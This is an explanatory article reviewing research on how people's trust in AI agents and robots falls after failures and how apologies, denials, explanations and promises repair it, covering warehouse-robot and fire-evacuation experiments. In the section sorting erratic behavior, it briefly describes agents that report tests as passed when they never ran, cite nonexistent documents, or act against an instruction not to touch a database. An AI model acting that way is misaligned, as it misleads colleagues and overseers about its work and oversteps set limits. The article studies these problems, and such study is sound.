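# How people who work with AI agents experience erratic behavior, and what repairs their trust

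## What trust in a machine colleague means, and how it is repaired

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Companies now run agents alongside their staff. The agents write code, edit shared documents, deal with customers and post in the same chat channels as everyone else. Some of their behavior is erratic, meaning that their colleagues did not expect it and cannot readily explain it. An agent may invent a figure, ignore an instruction, delete data or send somebody a hostile message. Psychologists and engineers study how people respond to such behavior as a matter of trust, and call the study of what helps afterwards trust repair. Much of this research predates language models and concerns autopilots, factory controllers and robots. Its main ideas come from studies of how people at work come to trust one another.

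When an agent at work does something strange, do its colleagues carry on as before, start checking its output, or stop using it? And what should they hear from the operator (the person or organization that set the agent up and lets it run) or the vendor (the company that makes or sells it)?

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control them. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, and predictability alone is not enough. The paper gives the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Employees don't bring him bad news because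 they can predict how he will react. Similarly, people who work with an agent that always invents sources can predict what it will do, but they would not trust it with a bibliography.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is what the person does with the machine, such as using it, checking it, overriding it or avoiding it. Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because she has even less confidence in her own skill. A survey of how staff feel about an agent is therefore a poor guide to whether they check its work.

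Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do at a given task. Too much trust leads to misuse. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Well-calibrated trust is also specific to each part of a system. In the factory simulations that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. It is probably harder to trust an agent with one task and not another when it drafts letters and edits the customer database under the same name and in the same tone.

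Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for judging someone trustworthy to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Lacking any one of these can make someone less trustworthy, even if the other two are present. For example, an honest and kind mentor may still damage a protégé's career if the mentor does not know who in the company should hear what.

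Mayer and colleagues defined trust for a party whom people perceive as acting with a will of its own, so their model fits machines awkwardly. Lee and See pointed out that automation has no intentions, and proposed replacing ability with the machine's performance, integrity with the process by which it works, and benevolence with the purpose its designers gave it. But they added that people may read motives into automation as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. An agent that writes "I" in a team chat all day encourages its colleagues to do this.

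### What a machine can say afterwards

A trust violation is an event that lowers trust because the machine failed or broke an expectation. Trust repair is whatever the machine, its operator or its vendor then says or does to restore trust, including technical fixes. Most experiments have tested verbal repairs. Esterwood and Robert, in *Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), compared the four usual ones by having a simulated robot use them after it picked up the wrong box. An apology expresses remorse ("I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time"). An explanation gives the reason for the error, though the one in this study gave little detail ("I see, that was the wrong serial number"). A promise states an intention to do better ("I'll do better next time and get the right box"). A denial rejects the blame and usually places it elsewhere. The robot insisted that it had picked correctly and that "something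 else must have gone wrong."

These statements also differ in where they put the cause. An internal attribution puts it in the machine ("I misread the date"), and an external one puts it in outside circumstances ("the calendar gave me the wrong date"). *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) lists apologies and denials that fault another party or a process, as well as "gas-lighting", the flat statement that no error occurred. An AI agent can always blame an outside party, sometimes correctly, because it works from the operator's instructions, with other firms' tools, on the vendor's model.

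Recent work on robots favors admitting fault, and three papers from 2026 start from much the same findings. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for detecting and repairing robot failures, cites experiments in which an apology where the robot blamed itself worked better than a denial, and in some conditions a denial did worse than no repair at all. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that an apology with an explanation is among the most effective combinations, while a promise the robot later breaks reduces trust more than silence does. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) applies the same pairing to AI agents and advises matching the recovery to the type of failure. All of these verbal repairs become less effective as failures accumulate.

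*Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* (Ma, Wylie and colleagues, 2019) measured how much trust an apology restores among 221 Chinese undergraduates. Each student passed 20 tokens to an unseen, fictitious partner, and the experimenters tripled them. The partner then returned half of the 60, nothing, or nothing with a note of apology. In the next round, the students could pass as many of 20 new tokens as they liked. They passed an average of 16.4 if the partner had returned half, 7.4 if the partner had kept everything, and 11.7 if the partner had kept everything but apologized. The apology therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in tokens passed. Anger, hurt and similar feelings averaged 2.89 on a five-point scale with the apology and 2.80 without it, a difference well within chance. A repair that restores people's reliance may leave them as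 upset as before, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

### When apology is the weaker response

The partner in that game either apologized or kept quiet. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) compared apology with denial and found that the better choice depends on the accusation.

Their 200 participants, all business students, played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter reported what the applicant's former employer had told her: the applicant had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the videos the alleged cause was that she did not know the tax code, a matter of competence. In the other half she had done it on purpose, a matter of integrity. The applicant then either took responsibility, apologized and said that it would not happen again,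 or denied it, blamed office politics and said that the firm need not worry. Everything else in the footage was the same. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the tax code | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Understated the income on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
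| Understated the income on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apology worked better than denial when the applicant was accused of ignorance, but denial worked much better when she was accused of dishonesty. This reversal did not appear in ratings of her competence or on a general scale of willingness to take a risk on her. Even the better response did not fully restore the likelihood of hiring her in the main experiment. In a pilot with 71 other students, the accusation of ignorance lowered that likelihood from 5.28 to 3.26, and the accusation of dishonesty lowered it from 4.84 to 2.00.

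Kim and colleagues explained the reversal by how people interpret a single act. Even a competent accountant can have a bad day, so one mistake is weak evidence that she is incompetent. Apologizing for it does her little harm and signals that she means to do better. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person behaves honestly when it is useful or someone is watching. They therefore treat one dishonest act as proof of dishonesty, and even many honest acts do little to change that judgment. An apology then confirms the dishonest act, which matters more to people than the intention to do better.

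In a second experiment, with 444 students, a memo reported that the state accountancy board had investigated and found the applicant guilty or innocent. A guilty finding generally hurt her more if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologized, while a finding of innocence hurt her more if she had apologized. Among applicants found guilty of deliberate understatement, participants rated the integrity of those who had lied about it (2.72) about the same as that of those who had confessed (2.63), but they were less likely to hire the liars (2.82 against 4.07).

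Later studies complicate the advice without overturning it. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) showed in two further experiments that silence does not avoid the problems of the other responses, because like an apology it does not contest guilt, and like a denial it gives no sign of reform. Fuoli et al., in *Denial outperforms apology*, noted that experiments on trust between individuals have consistently favored denial for accusations of deliberate abuse, while specialists in crisis communication generally recommend that companies apologize. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people on how organizations should respond to an ethical failure, found apology "a double-edged sword" because people thought it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped, but it also had a drawback that the other two did not.

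These results don't justify a false denial by a person or a machine. The second experiment is closer to an AI agent's situation, because software usually leaves logs, and colleagues who doubt a denial can often check them. There are other reasons to be careful about applying the result to AI agents. The applicant was a stranger on a video, the raters were students, and the denial differed from the apology in two ways, by rejecting the blame and by shifting it to someone else. Still, Esterwood and Robert cite earlier robot experiments in which apology also worked better for failures of ability and denial for failures of integrity.

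### Four kinds of erratic behavior

Kim and colleagues noted that the act was the same in all of their videos, one wrong tax return. Only the explanation of its cause differed. People who work with an AI agent often see a strange result without a settled explanation for it. It helps to sort the behavior by what it makes them doubt about the agent.

A plain error, such as a wrong total or an email to the wrong client, mainly casts doubt on the agent's ability. Fabrication or concealment is worse. When an agent cites a document that does not exist, or reports that a test passed when it never ran, it looks to the reader like lying and casts doubt on the agent's earlier reports, even though the internal process may be no different from getting a sum wrong. An agent may also break an instruction, such as an order not to touch a certain database. This could be a lapse of ability (it lost track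 of the order in a long task) or of integrity (it had the order available and acted against it), and experiments with robots that fail by choice suggest that the difference matters to people. Finally, socially strange or hostile conduct, such as insulting a colleague or claiming a private life, damages people's sense that the machine is on their side (its benevolence), even if its work is faultless. The applicant experiments do not directly test this, because they varied only competence and integrity.

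### A worked example

Suppose a colleague has given an agent 38 similar jobs and all 38 came out well. She can accept the next one unchecked or spend $15 worth of her time checking it. An undetected failure costs $500. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 3 percent, because 3 percent of $500 is $15.

To estimate that chance, she can start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before she has seen any work. After *n* jobs with *f* failures, the expected failure rate is (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With 38 jobs and no failures, it is 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. The expected loss from not checking is then $12.50, which is less than a check costs, so she is right to let the job through.

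Job 39 fails. The estimated chance of failure rises to 2 in 41 and the expected loss to about $24.40, so checking is now worth the cost. After 25 further successes the expected loss is still $15.15. After the 26th it is $14.93, and she can stop checking. Her loss of confidence will have led to 26 checks costing $390, nearly as much as the direct damage from the failure.

An apology or a promise that an error will not happen again does not change an agent's record of successful jobs. A person's apology may be some evidence that they will act differently, because regret tends to go with a change of conduct, but a language model's apology is weaker evidence. *From Apology to Action* (2026), which had language-model agents apologize and compensate each other in a game of cooperation, concluded that an apology is limited evidence of whether the agent will cooperate next, since an agent could apologize,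 compensate the other agent and then defect.

Evidence of a fix does change the numbers. If the vendor finds the cause, removes it and shows 26 clean runs on jobs like hers, those runs count as much as 26 successes of her own. If she has good reason to think that the cause is gone and nothing else has changed, she can disregard the failure and return to the earlier figure of 1 in 40 at once. She can't do this if the repair replaces the whole model, because the 38 old successes then belong partly to a different machine. A true explanation can also help if she can check it and use it. Lee and See found that people will rely on faulty automation when they know the fault in advance. They also found that trust recovers after a passing failure, but during a lasting one it keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it.

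The example assumes that the failure rate is constant, that jobs are alike and independent, that every failure costs $500, that a check always catches the fault, and that she always eventually learns whether a job succeeded. Real work often breaks these assumptions. The formula also describes what she should conclude, which is not quite what people do. Lee and See considered such expected-value calculations a useful standard for trust but doubted that they describe how it develops. Measured trust drops most right after a fault, but both the fall and the recovery are spread over time.

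A strange failure can justify a larger change than the formula gives, because it casts doubt on the formula's assumptions. If the agent reported success on job 39 when it had failed, the only evidence for some of the 38 earlier successes may be the agent's own reports. Suppose she had independently confirmed only 19 of them. Counting only those, the estimate after the failure is 2 in 22, the expected loss is about $45, and she needs 45 more successes before she can stop checking, instead of 26. A deleted database breaks a different assumption, that every failure costs $500. A hostile message may show that the agent can fail in ways nobody had considered, and its old record is weak evidence about those. People react to strange failures in a similar way. Lee and See reported that trust tends to follow a system's worst behavior, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust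 more than a large, constant error. This is less irrational than it can look to an engineer counting losses, because someone deciding what to hand over next can correct for a constant error.

### Restoring trust or calibrating it

Researchers disagree about what repair is for. Some aim to restore trust, and see its loss as the danger. Esterwood and Robert, for example, start from the premise that people and robots cannot work well together without trust, and that robots, like human teammates, make mistakes that undermine it. By repair they mean the effort to restore trust after a real or perceived violation. A good argument for this aim is that people who stop using a machine also stop seeing what it does, so they have no chance to correct their distrust. Lee and See thought this might be one reason why trust failed to recover fully in experiments even after the automation had improved.

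De Visser and colleagues want people's trust in a machine to match its trustworthiness, whether that means raising trust or lowering it. They use the word "repair" only when trust is too low. When it is too high they call for "trust dampening", in which the machine warns that it may do badly, admits low confidence or asks for help. They consider even a lucky guess a problem, because the machine's teammates will then expect too much of it. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, agrees that the goal is not to maximize trust, and cites the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car whose backup operator had been streaming a television show. She also concedes that trust will never be calibrated perfectly, because people do not judge precisely and nobody can define a machine's trustworthiness exactly.

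When trust has fallen too far, restoring it and calibrating it both mean raising it. If the colleague with the 39 jobs gave up the agent altogether over one $500 mistake, researchers with either aim would want her to use it again. The aims conflict when her reaction is sensible. She ought to be checking the agent's work after the failure, so an apology warm enough to make her stop would restore her trust but leave it badly calibrated, at an expected cost of about $9 a job. Her trust rating could rise in both cases, so to distinguish them a study has to record how reliable the machine was and whether people went on checking it.

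## A warehouse robot that made three mistakes

Many experiments on trust repair involve a single failure, but people who work with a faulty machine usually see several and may hear the same apology after each one. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested how well the usual repairs work after repeated failures. Participants worked with a simulated robot that made three mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. The study had 240 participants, according to the university's account, *Robot* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023).

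### Ten boxes, three of them wrong

The robot and the participant had to load ten boxes onto a conveyor belt. The robot picked up each box and presented it to the participant, who compared its serial number with the one on a monitor, then approved or rejected it. The team gained a point for processing a correct box and lost one for an incorrect box, and the screens also showed how long each box took (Esterwood, 2023, *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*). A wrong pick therefore wasted time and a chance to score, even if the participant caught it.

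Esterwood and Robert used this simulated warehouse in several experiments. *Having the Right Attitude* reports a smaller one, from 2022, that gives the closest view of what happens at each mistake. Its 100 participants were split into five groups of 20. Four groups each got a different repair, a one-line apology, denial, explanation or promise that the robot gave aloud and as text on the screen. The fifth group's robot made the same mistakes and stayed silent. The wrong boxes were always the third, sixth and ninth, which made the robot 70 percent reliable. (Earlier research had found that automation improves performance only when it is more than 67 percent reliable.) Participants answered three questions about their trust just before and just after each wrong box. A further group had a robot that made no mistakes. People with the silent robot lost 1.08 points more trust than that group at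 the first mistake, 0.93 more at the second and 1.00 more at the third.

These losses are surprisingly even. Under the formula in the worked example above, someone who had seen only these boxes would put the chance of a wrong one at 25 percent before the first mistake and 40 percent after it, a rise of 15 points. The second mistake would raise the estimate by about 9 points and the third by about 6, because each new failure is added to a longer record. A trust scale is not a probability, but on this evidence the loss of trust from each mistake did not shrink as fast as the formula predicts.

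The larger 2023 experiment measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, using a nine-item questionnaire on its ability, benevolence and integrity. After three mistakes, no repair fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness or its perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises all restored its perceived benevolence, about equally well. Denials were consistently the least effective.

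Participants filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show how their ratings changed from one mistake to the next. Esterwood lists this as a limitation. Apologies may have restored the robot's perceived ability after the first mistake and then stopped working, or they may never have restored it.

Esterwood and Robert's preliminary 2021 experiment, with 164 people, had suggested sharper differences between the repairs. Explanations led to the highest ratings for integrity and promises to the highest for benevolence, while no repair did significantly better than another on ability. Half the participants worked with a human-like robot and half with a mechanical arm. Promises tended to produce the best integrity ratings when the arm made them and the worst when the human-like robot did. By 2023 the differences between apologies, explanations and promises had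 largely disappeared, so the earlier figures are a poor basis for choosing between them.

The mistakes may also have barely damaged the robot's perceived benevolence, which makes its recovery after the apologies and promises less impressive. Picking the wrong box gives people little reason to think that a robot wishes them ill. Esterwood and Robert cite an earlier study in which a robot's reliability affected its perceived ability and integrity but not its perceived benevolence.

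### What "not fully restored" means

Participants rated trustworthiness only once, so there was no earlier rating to compare against. "Fully restored" must therefore refer to a comparison with other people, presumably those whose robot made no mistakes. A repair that falls short of full restoration can still be worthwhile, like the apology in the token game described earlier, which made up for only part of the loss.

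Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants to estimate how much better repairs work than silence. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repairs did better, and that apologies and explanations did best. But Esterwood called the gain over silence "so small that it's not practically meaningful."

Fully restoring trust in the warehouse robot would have been a mistake anyway, because it got three boxes in ten wrong and nothing it said made it as capable as a faultless robot. Participants were about right to judge that it meant well but was not very good at picking boxes. Esterwood made a similar point in the School of Information's account, saying that a robot should be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to repair anyone's trust.

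The paper's title suggests that people give a robot three chances. Robert said the results supported the three-strikes adage, though he called three only "a possible limit." Other researchers have been less careful. For instance, *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites the experiment to support a "three strikes" limit on repair.

The experiment stopped at three mistakes. To find a threshold, researchers would have to measure trustworthiness after every mistake and continue past the third. Other evidence doesn't suggest that the third mistake is special either. In the 2022 experiment, it reduced trust about as much as the first, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people became less willing to give a robot further work after as few as two errors. The design also doesn't separate the number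 of mistakes from their rate, which matters because three wrong boxes in ten is a poor record but three in a thousand might be an excellent one. An AI agent that does hundreds of jobs a week will soon make its third mistake, so its colleagues' trust probably doesn't depend on the count alone.

### Who is persuaded

Before their 2022 experiment, Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier work on robot apologies. Three studies found that apologies repaired trust, three found no effect, and one found that they made things worse. The pair suspected that repairs work on only some people, so they began by asking participants how they felt about working with a robot, for example whether they would enjoy it.

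On average across participants, the choice of repair made no significant difference after any of the three mistakes. People's attitude toward working with robots mattered only after the second mistake, and mainly for promises. Those who liked the idea lost less trust when the robot promised to do better. Among those who did not, a promise was possibly the worst of the four repairs.

Esterwood and Robert attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new information contradicts what they believe. A promise lets an enthusiast go on believing that the robot is good at its job, whereas an apology confirms that it failed. This is plausible, but they did not measure dissonance. They had also expected repairs to work best after the first mistake, and explained why the second mattered only after they had the results. Each group had 20 people, and the effect appeared after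 only one of the three mistakes, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design robots.

In the next experiment, in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) assigned 400 people to five larger groups of 80 each. In four groups the robot made mistakes and then apologized, denied, promised or stayed silent, depending on the group. In the fifth it made no mistakes. Before starting, participants rated how much they thought the robot could feel things, such as fear or joy, and how much it could plan and pursue goals.

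People who thought that the robot could feel responded better to its apologies. For each extra point on the scale measuring this belief, the change in trust after a mistake was 0.44 points more favorable if the robot apologized, 0.32 if it denied the mistake and 0.15 if it stayed silent. If it promised to do better, the belief made no difference (−0.01). People who attribute feelings to a robot may simply be more forgiving, so the other figures need to be compared with the one for silence. Only the figure for apologies was significantly higher, so the evidence about denials is weaker. Thinking that the robot could plan and pursue goals did not detectably change the effect of any repair, although Esterwood and Robert had expected it to, especially for promises.

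They found no clear sign that these effects faded between the first mistake and the third. They think apologies and denials can stay effective over several violations among people who believe the robot has feelings, which is hard to reconcile with a general three-strikes rule.

Designers might also make each apology more effective by making the robot friendly and presenting it as having emotions. Esterwood and Robert warn that this could be deceptive, and that if a robot cannot do the task better, an effective apology will lead people to trust it when they should not.

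### A robot that notices its mistakes

The warehouse robot existed only on a screen and always failed in the same way. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* tested 54 people, mostly students and staff at an Australian university, with a real one-armed robot. Each participant solved six tangram puzzles with the robot, fitting seven flat pieces into an outline. The robot placed four pieces and the participant three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot failed once: it froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to grip a piece but carried on as if holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw one of each.

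Average trust fell from 6.66 on a seven-point scale after the faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure, then stayed roughly level. Neither the number of failures so far nor their variety had a significant effect on it. But after the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds of failure rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice, perhaps because a new kind of failure suggests that more than one part is broken. This difference had disappeared by the third failure.

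The robot's reaction mattered more than the sequence. Each participant saw three reactions, one per failure. In one, the robot did not acknowledge the failure. In another, it said that "something might have gone wrong with me," apologized and asked the participant to make any necessary fixes. In the third, it named the fault ("I didn't fully close my gripper, so I couldn't place the object"), apologized and fixed the problem if there was anything to fix. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, both kinds of acknowledgment left trust clearly higher than no acknowledgment did. Naming the fault did not raise trust significantly more than the vague acknowledgment. After a freeze, acknowledgment made no reliable difference, possibly because the robot had already resumed work and there was nothing to fix.

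When the robot did not acknowledge a failure, some participants felt lost or annoyed and did not know whether to step in. One said of a misplaced piece that "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." When the robot asked for help, some people were glad to join in, while others thought it should have fixed the problem itself. Esterwood and Robert's experiments measured trust but not these feelings.

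The reactions combined several things, so the study can't show how much the apology, the diagnosis, the request for help or the physical correction each contributed. The experimenters had also told participants that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, which may have made its silence look worse. Still, a vague admission with a request for help did nearly as well in this study as a correct diagnosis, and it is much easier to build.

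### When the robot promises and fails again

When a robot promises to do better, its next failure breaks that promise. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied this in *Robot Broken Promise?*, a 2023 online experiment in which a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its non-verbal signals. The robot apologized, and in some versions it also gave a warning or made a promise. The result is the one mentioned earlier from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, that a broken promise reduced trust more than silence did.

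Esterwood and Robert did not find this penalty. By the end of their 2023 experiment, the robot that made promises had made three and had failed twice since the first, yet promises restored trustworthiness about as well as apologies and explanations. The wording may have helped, because the robot promised to get the right box "next time," and the next box was always right, since the wrong ones came third, sixth and ninth. Participants may have counted the promise as kept, or taken it as a polite phrase. These experiments don't settle the matter, but promising again after a second failure seems unwise when the best known result is that it works about as well as an apology.

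Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, followed people through many more failures. They recruited 19 people online and analyzed data from the 16 who seemed to take the task seriously. Each person handled 60 medicine deliveries in a simulated hospital, choosing each time whether to send a robot on its own or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded on its own 75 percent of the time. When it failed, it gave a short explanation, a longer one that described a remedy, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

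The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it from what people did. In the high state, people sent the robot alone on every delivery to a single room and on 91 percent of those to several rooms. In the low state they did so about half the time. The model then gives the probability that each event keeps trust high or raises it from low to high:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
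|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 100% | 21% |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Robot fails, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Person steers the robot | 14% | 0% |

Denial was the message that best kept people's trust, but it did not help regain trust once they had lost it. The long explanation was the best message for regaining trust, though a single successful delivery was twice as likely to restore it. People who steered the robot themselves never moved from low trust to high, which fits the worry that people who avoid a machine don't get to see it do well.

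After an apology with a promise, people with high trust lost it in a third of cases, more than after any other message. The promise may not be the reason. The robots kept failing as often as before, but every delivery introduced a robot with a different name, so no robot broke its own promise. One of the long explanations also included an assurance that the fault would not recur. The figures are also rough, because even if nobody had ever steered, 16 people with 60 deliveries each would have seen only about 240 failures, divided among four messages and two levels of trust. And because every failure was followed by a message, the experiment cannot show whether any of the messages was better than none.

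The scoring makes it harder to treat these results as good news about trust repair. Participants gained 50 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 whenever they steered it. At 75 percent reliability, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87 percent of the time to match steering. Sending it alone could still be reasonable because steering took effort, but judged by points alone, people in the high-trust state trusted it too much, and a denial that kept them in that state was bad for their scores. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot really is at fault, because such denials are deceptive.

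### Short tasks and no second day

Esterwood and Robert recruited their participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The ten boxes and the questionnaires together took 15 to 25 minutes. In the experiment on beliefs about the robot's mind, 296 people, more than four in ten of those who took part, failed the attention checks and had to be replaced. The stakes were low, since anyone could catch a wrong box by comparing two serial numbers, and in that experiment catching one earned a point.

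Participants in the warehouse also had to check every box, whether or not they trusted the robot. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people would rely on it, for example whether a busy person would stop checking after an apology. The delivery experiment did record what people chose to do, but it had only 16 participants.

None of these participants had to work with the same robot the next day, and trust may develop differently when people know a robot for longer. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites a study in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another study, logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system more as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections.

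## Robots that led people into danger by error, by choice or by lying

People in the warehouse experiments could rate the robot but could not turn it away. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner of the Georgia Institute of Technology gave people that choice in a series of experiments between 2015 and 2017. A robot guided people badly and then offered to guide them again, usually out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Each person either followed the robot or left it, so the researchers could compare what people did with what they said about trusting it.

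### Following a guide that has already failed

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) begins with an experiment in a virtual maze. Online participants could earn a $1 bonus by finding the exit within 30 seconds, and the bonus shrank to nothing over the next minute. They could take a robot guide or go alone. Beforehand, they read that people with a good robot typically earned about $1, people with a bad one about nothing, and people without one about 50 cents, so the robot was worth taking only if it was more likely than not to be a good guide. After the first maze, they chose again for a second.

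Sixty of the people who took the robot as a guide saw it do badly in the first maze. It either wandered before finding the exit or stopped in a corner well short of it. Even so, 42 of the 60 took the robot again, and 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it. Some were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. Among 30 people whose robot had gone straight to the exit, 25 took it again, which is not a significantly higher proportion.

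The second version had no bonus. It asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency, and a countdown showed how long their character had left to get out alive. Fewer people used the robot at the start (70 percent, against 85 percent in the first version), and many said they would not rely on a machine for their survival. After a bad first round, only about half used it again, compared with 29 of 30 after a good one. Stated trust fell by about as much as use did. In the second round, the correlation between stated trust and use was 0.75, against 0.42 in the first version.

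In the mazes, people's reliance on the robot differed widely from their stated trust only when they stood to lose a dollar. Robinette and colleagues took this as a warning against using small bonuses to create risk in experiments. The result also matters for interpreting usage figures at work, where people often risk little by handing an unreliable agent a search or a first draft. They may keep using such an agent out of curiosity, or because they have nothing better, without trusting it.

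### Real smoke

A physical version of the emergency produced a very different result. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a real robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students and did not know what the study was about. The robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back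 of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had watched it fail a few minutes earlier. The researchers tried worse failures on the remaining volunteers. For several, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most of these people still did not leave by the way they had come in. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports that, in total, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not.

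Most of the volunteers had noticed the robot's early mistake, and Wagner considers several explanations for why they followed it anyway. Some said that they did not feel in immediate danger, or took the smoke to be part of the experiment. Many never noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot. People in emergencies also tend to become passive and accept instructions. Wagner adds that if the volunteers did not realize they had a choice, their behavior may not have involved trust.

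These explanations call for different remedies. People who missed the exit sign need a better sign, while people who defer to the robot because it looks official need it to say that it is unreliable. Robinette favored the second remedy, telling Research & Development World that "robots need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted." The experiment doesn't show which remedy would have worked. It also doesn't rule out that the volunteers assumed a university's robot would not lead them into a fire.

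*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from a later physical evacuation, with 112 participants rather than 42. When a smoke alarm went off, a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent of them followed it. People also defer to robots when there is no alarm. Wagner describes a study in which a robot waited outside a locked dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and thirteen of them let it in anyway.

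Questionnaires were a poor guide to behavior in the smoke, as they were in the maze, but for a different reason. In the smoke, 81 percent of participants indicated that following the robot meant they had trusted it. Wagner thinks they inferred this trust afterward from what they had done. In the maze for money, people had relied on the robot without claiming to trust it.

### An apology at the moment of decision

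The Georgia Tech group had already tested whether a few words could restore people's trust in a robot. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot lead each participant through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or with a pointless detour around another room. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. Among the 319 people analyzed, 71 percent of those whose robot had gone directly to the room followed it in the fire, compared with 24 percent of those whose robot had taken the detour.

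In other groups, the robot took the detour and then either apologized for how long it had taken or promised to be a better guide. It gave this message on arrival at the meeting room or during the fire, as the participant was choosing a way out. Both messages significantly raised the number of participants who followed the robot when given during the fire, but neither did on arrival. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports that, for apologies and promises combined, 40 percent followed the robot after an early message and 79 percent after a late one. An empty speech bubble during the fire had no significant effect, so the words seem to have mattered, not just the appearance of a speech bubble.

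Only a one-question survey and a short paragraph about the fire separated the two moments, and the analysis left out anyone who could not remember the message, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why timing mattered. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" is weak because there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" commits the robot to something definite. This fits the promises better than the apologies, because the late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies was not statistically significant.

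Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and varied the conditions. These are the percentages of participants who followed the robot out:

| Condition | Early message | Late message |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, original timing | 23% | 70% |
| Fire, shorter survey before it | 33% | 58% |
| No fire, participants simply asked to leave | 42% | 50% |

The first row confirms the earlier result. When the late message appeared for only three seconds, 53 percent of people followed the robot, which suggests that the message had to be read and absorbed to work. Shortening the survey moved both figures toward the middle, as might happen if memories of the mistake and the apology both fade quickly, but neither change was statistically significant.

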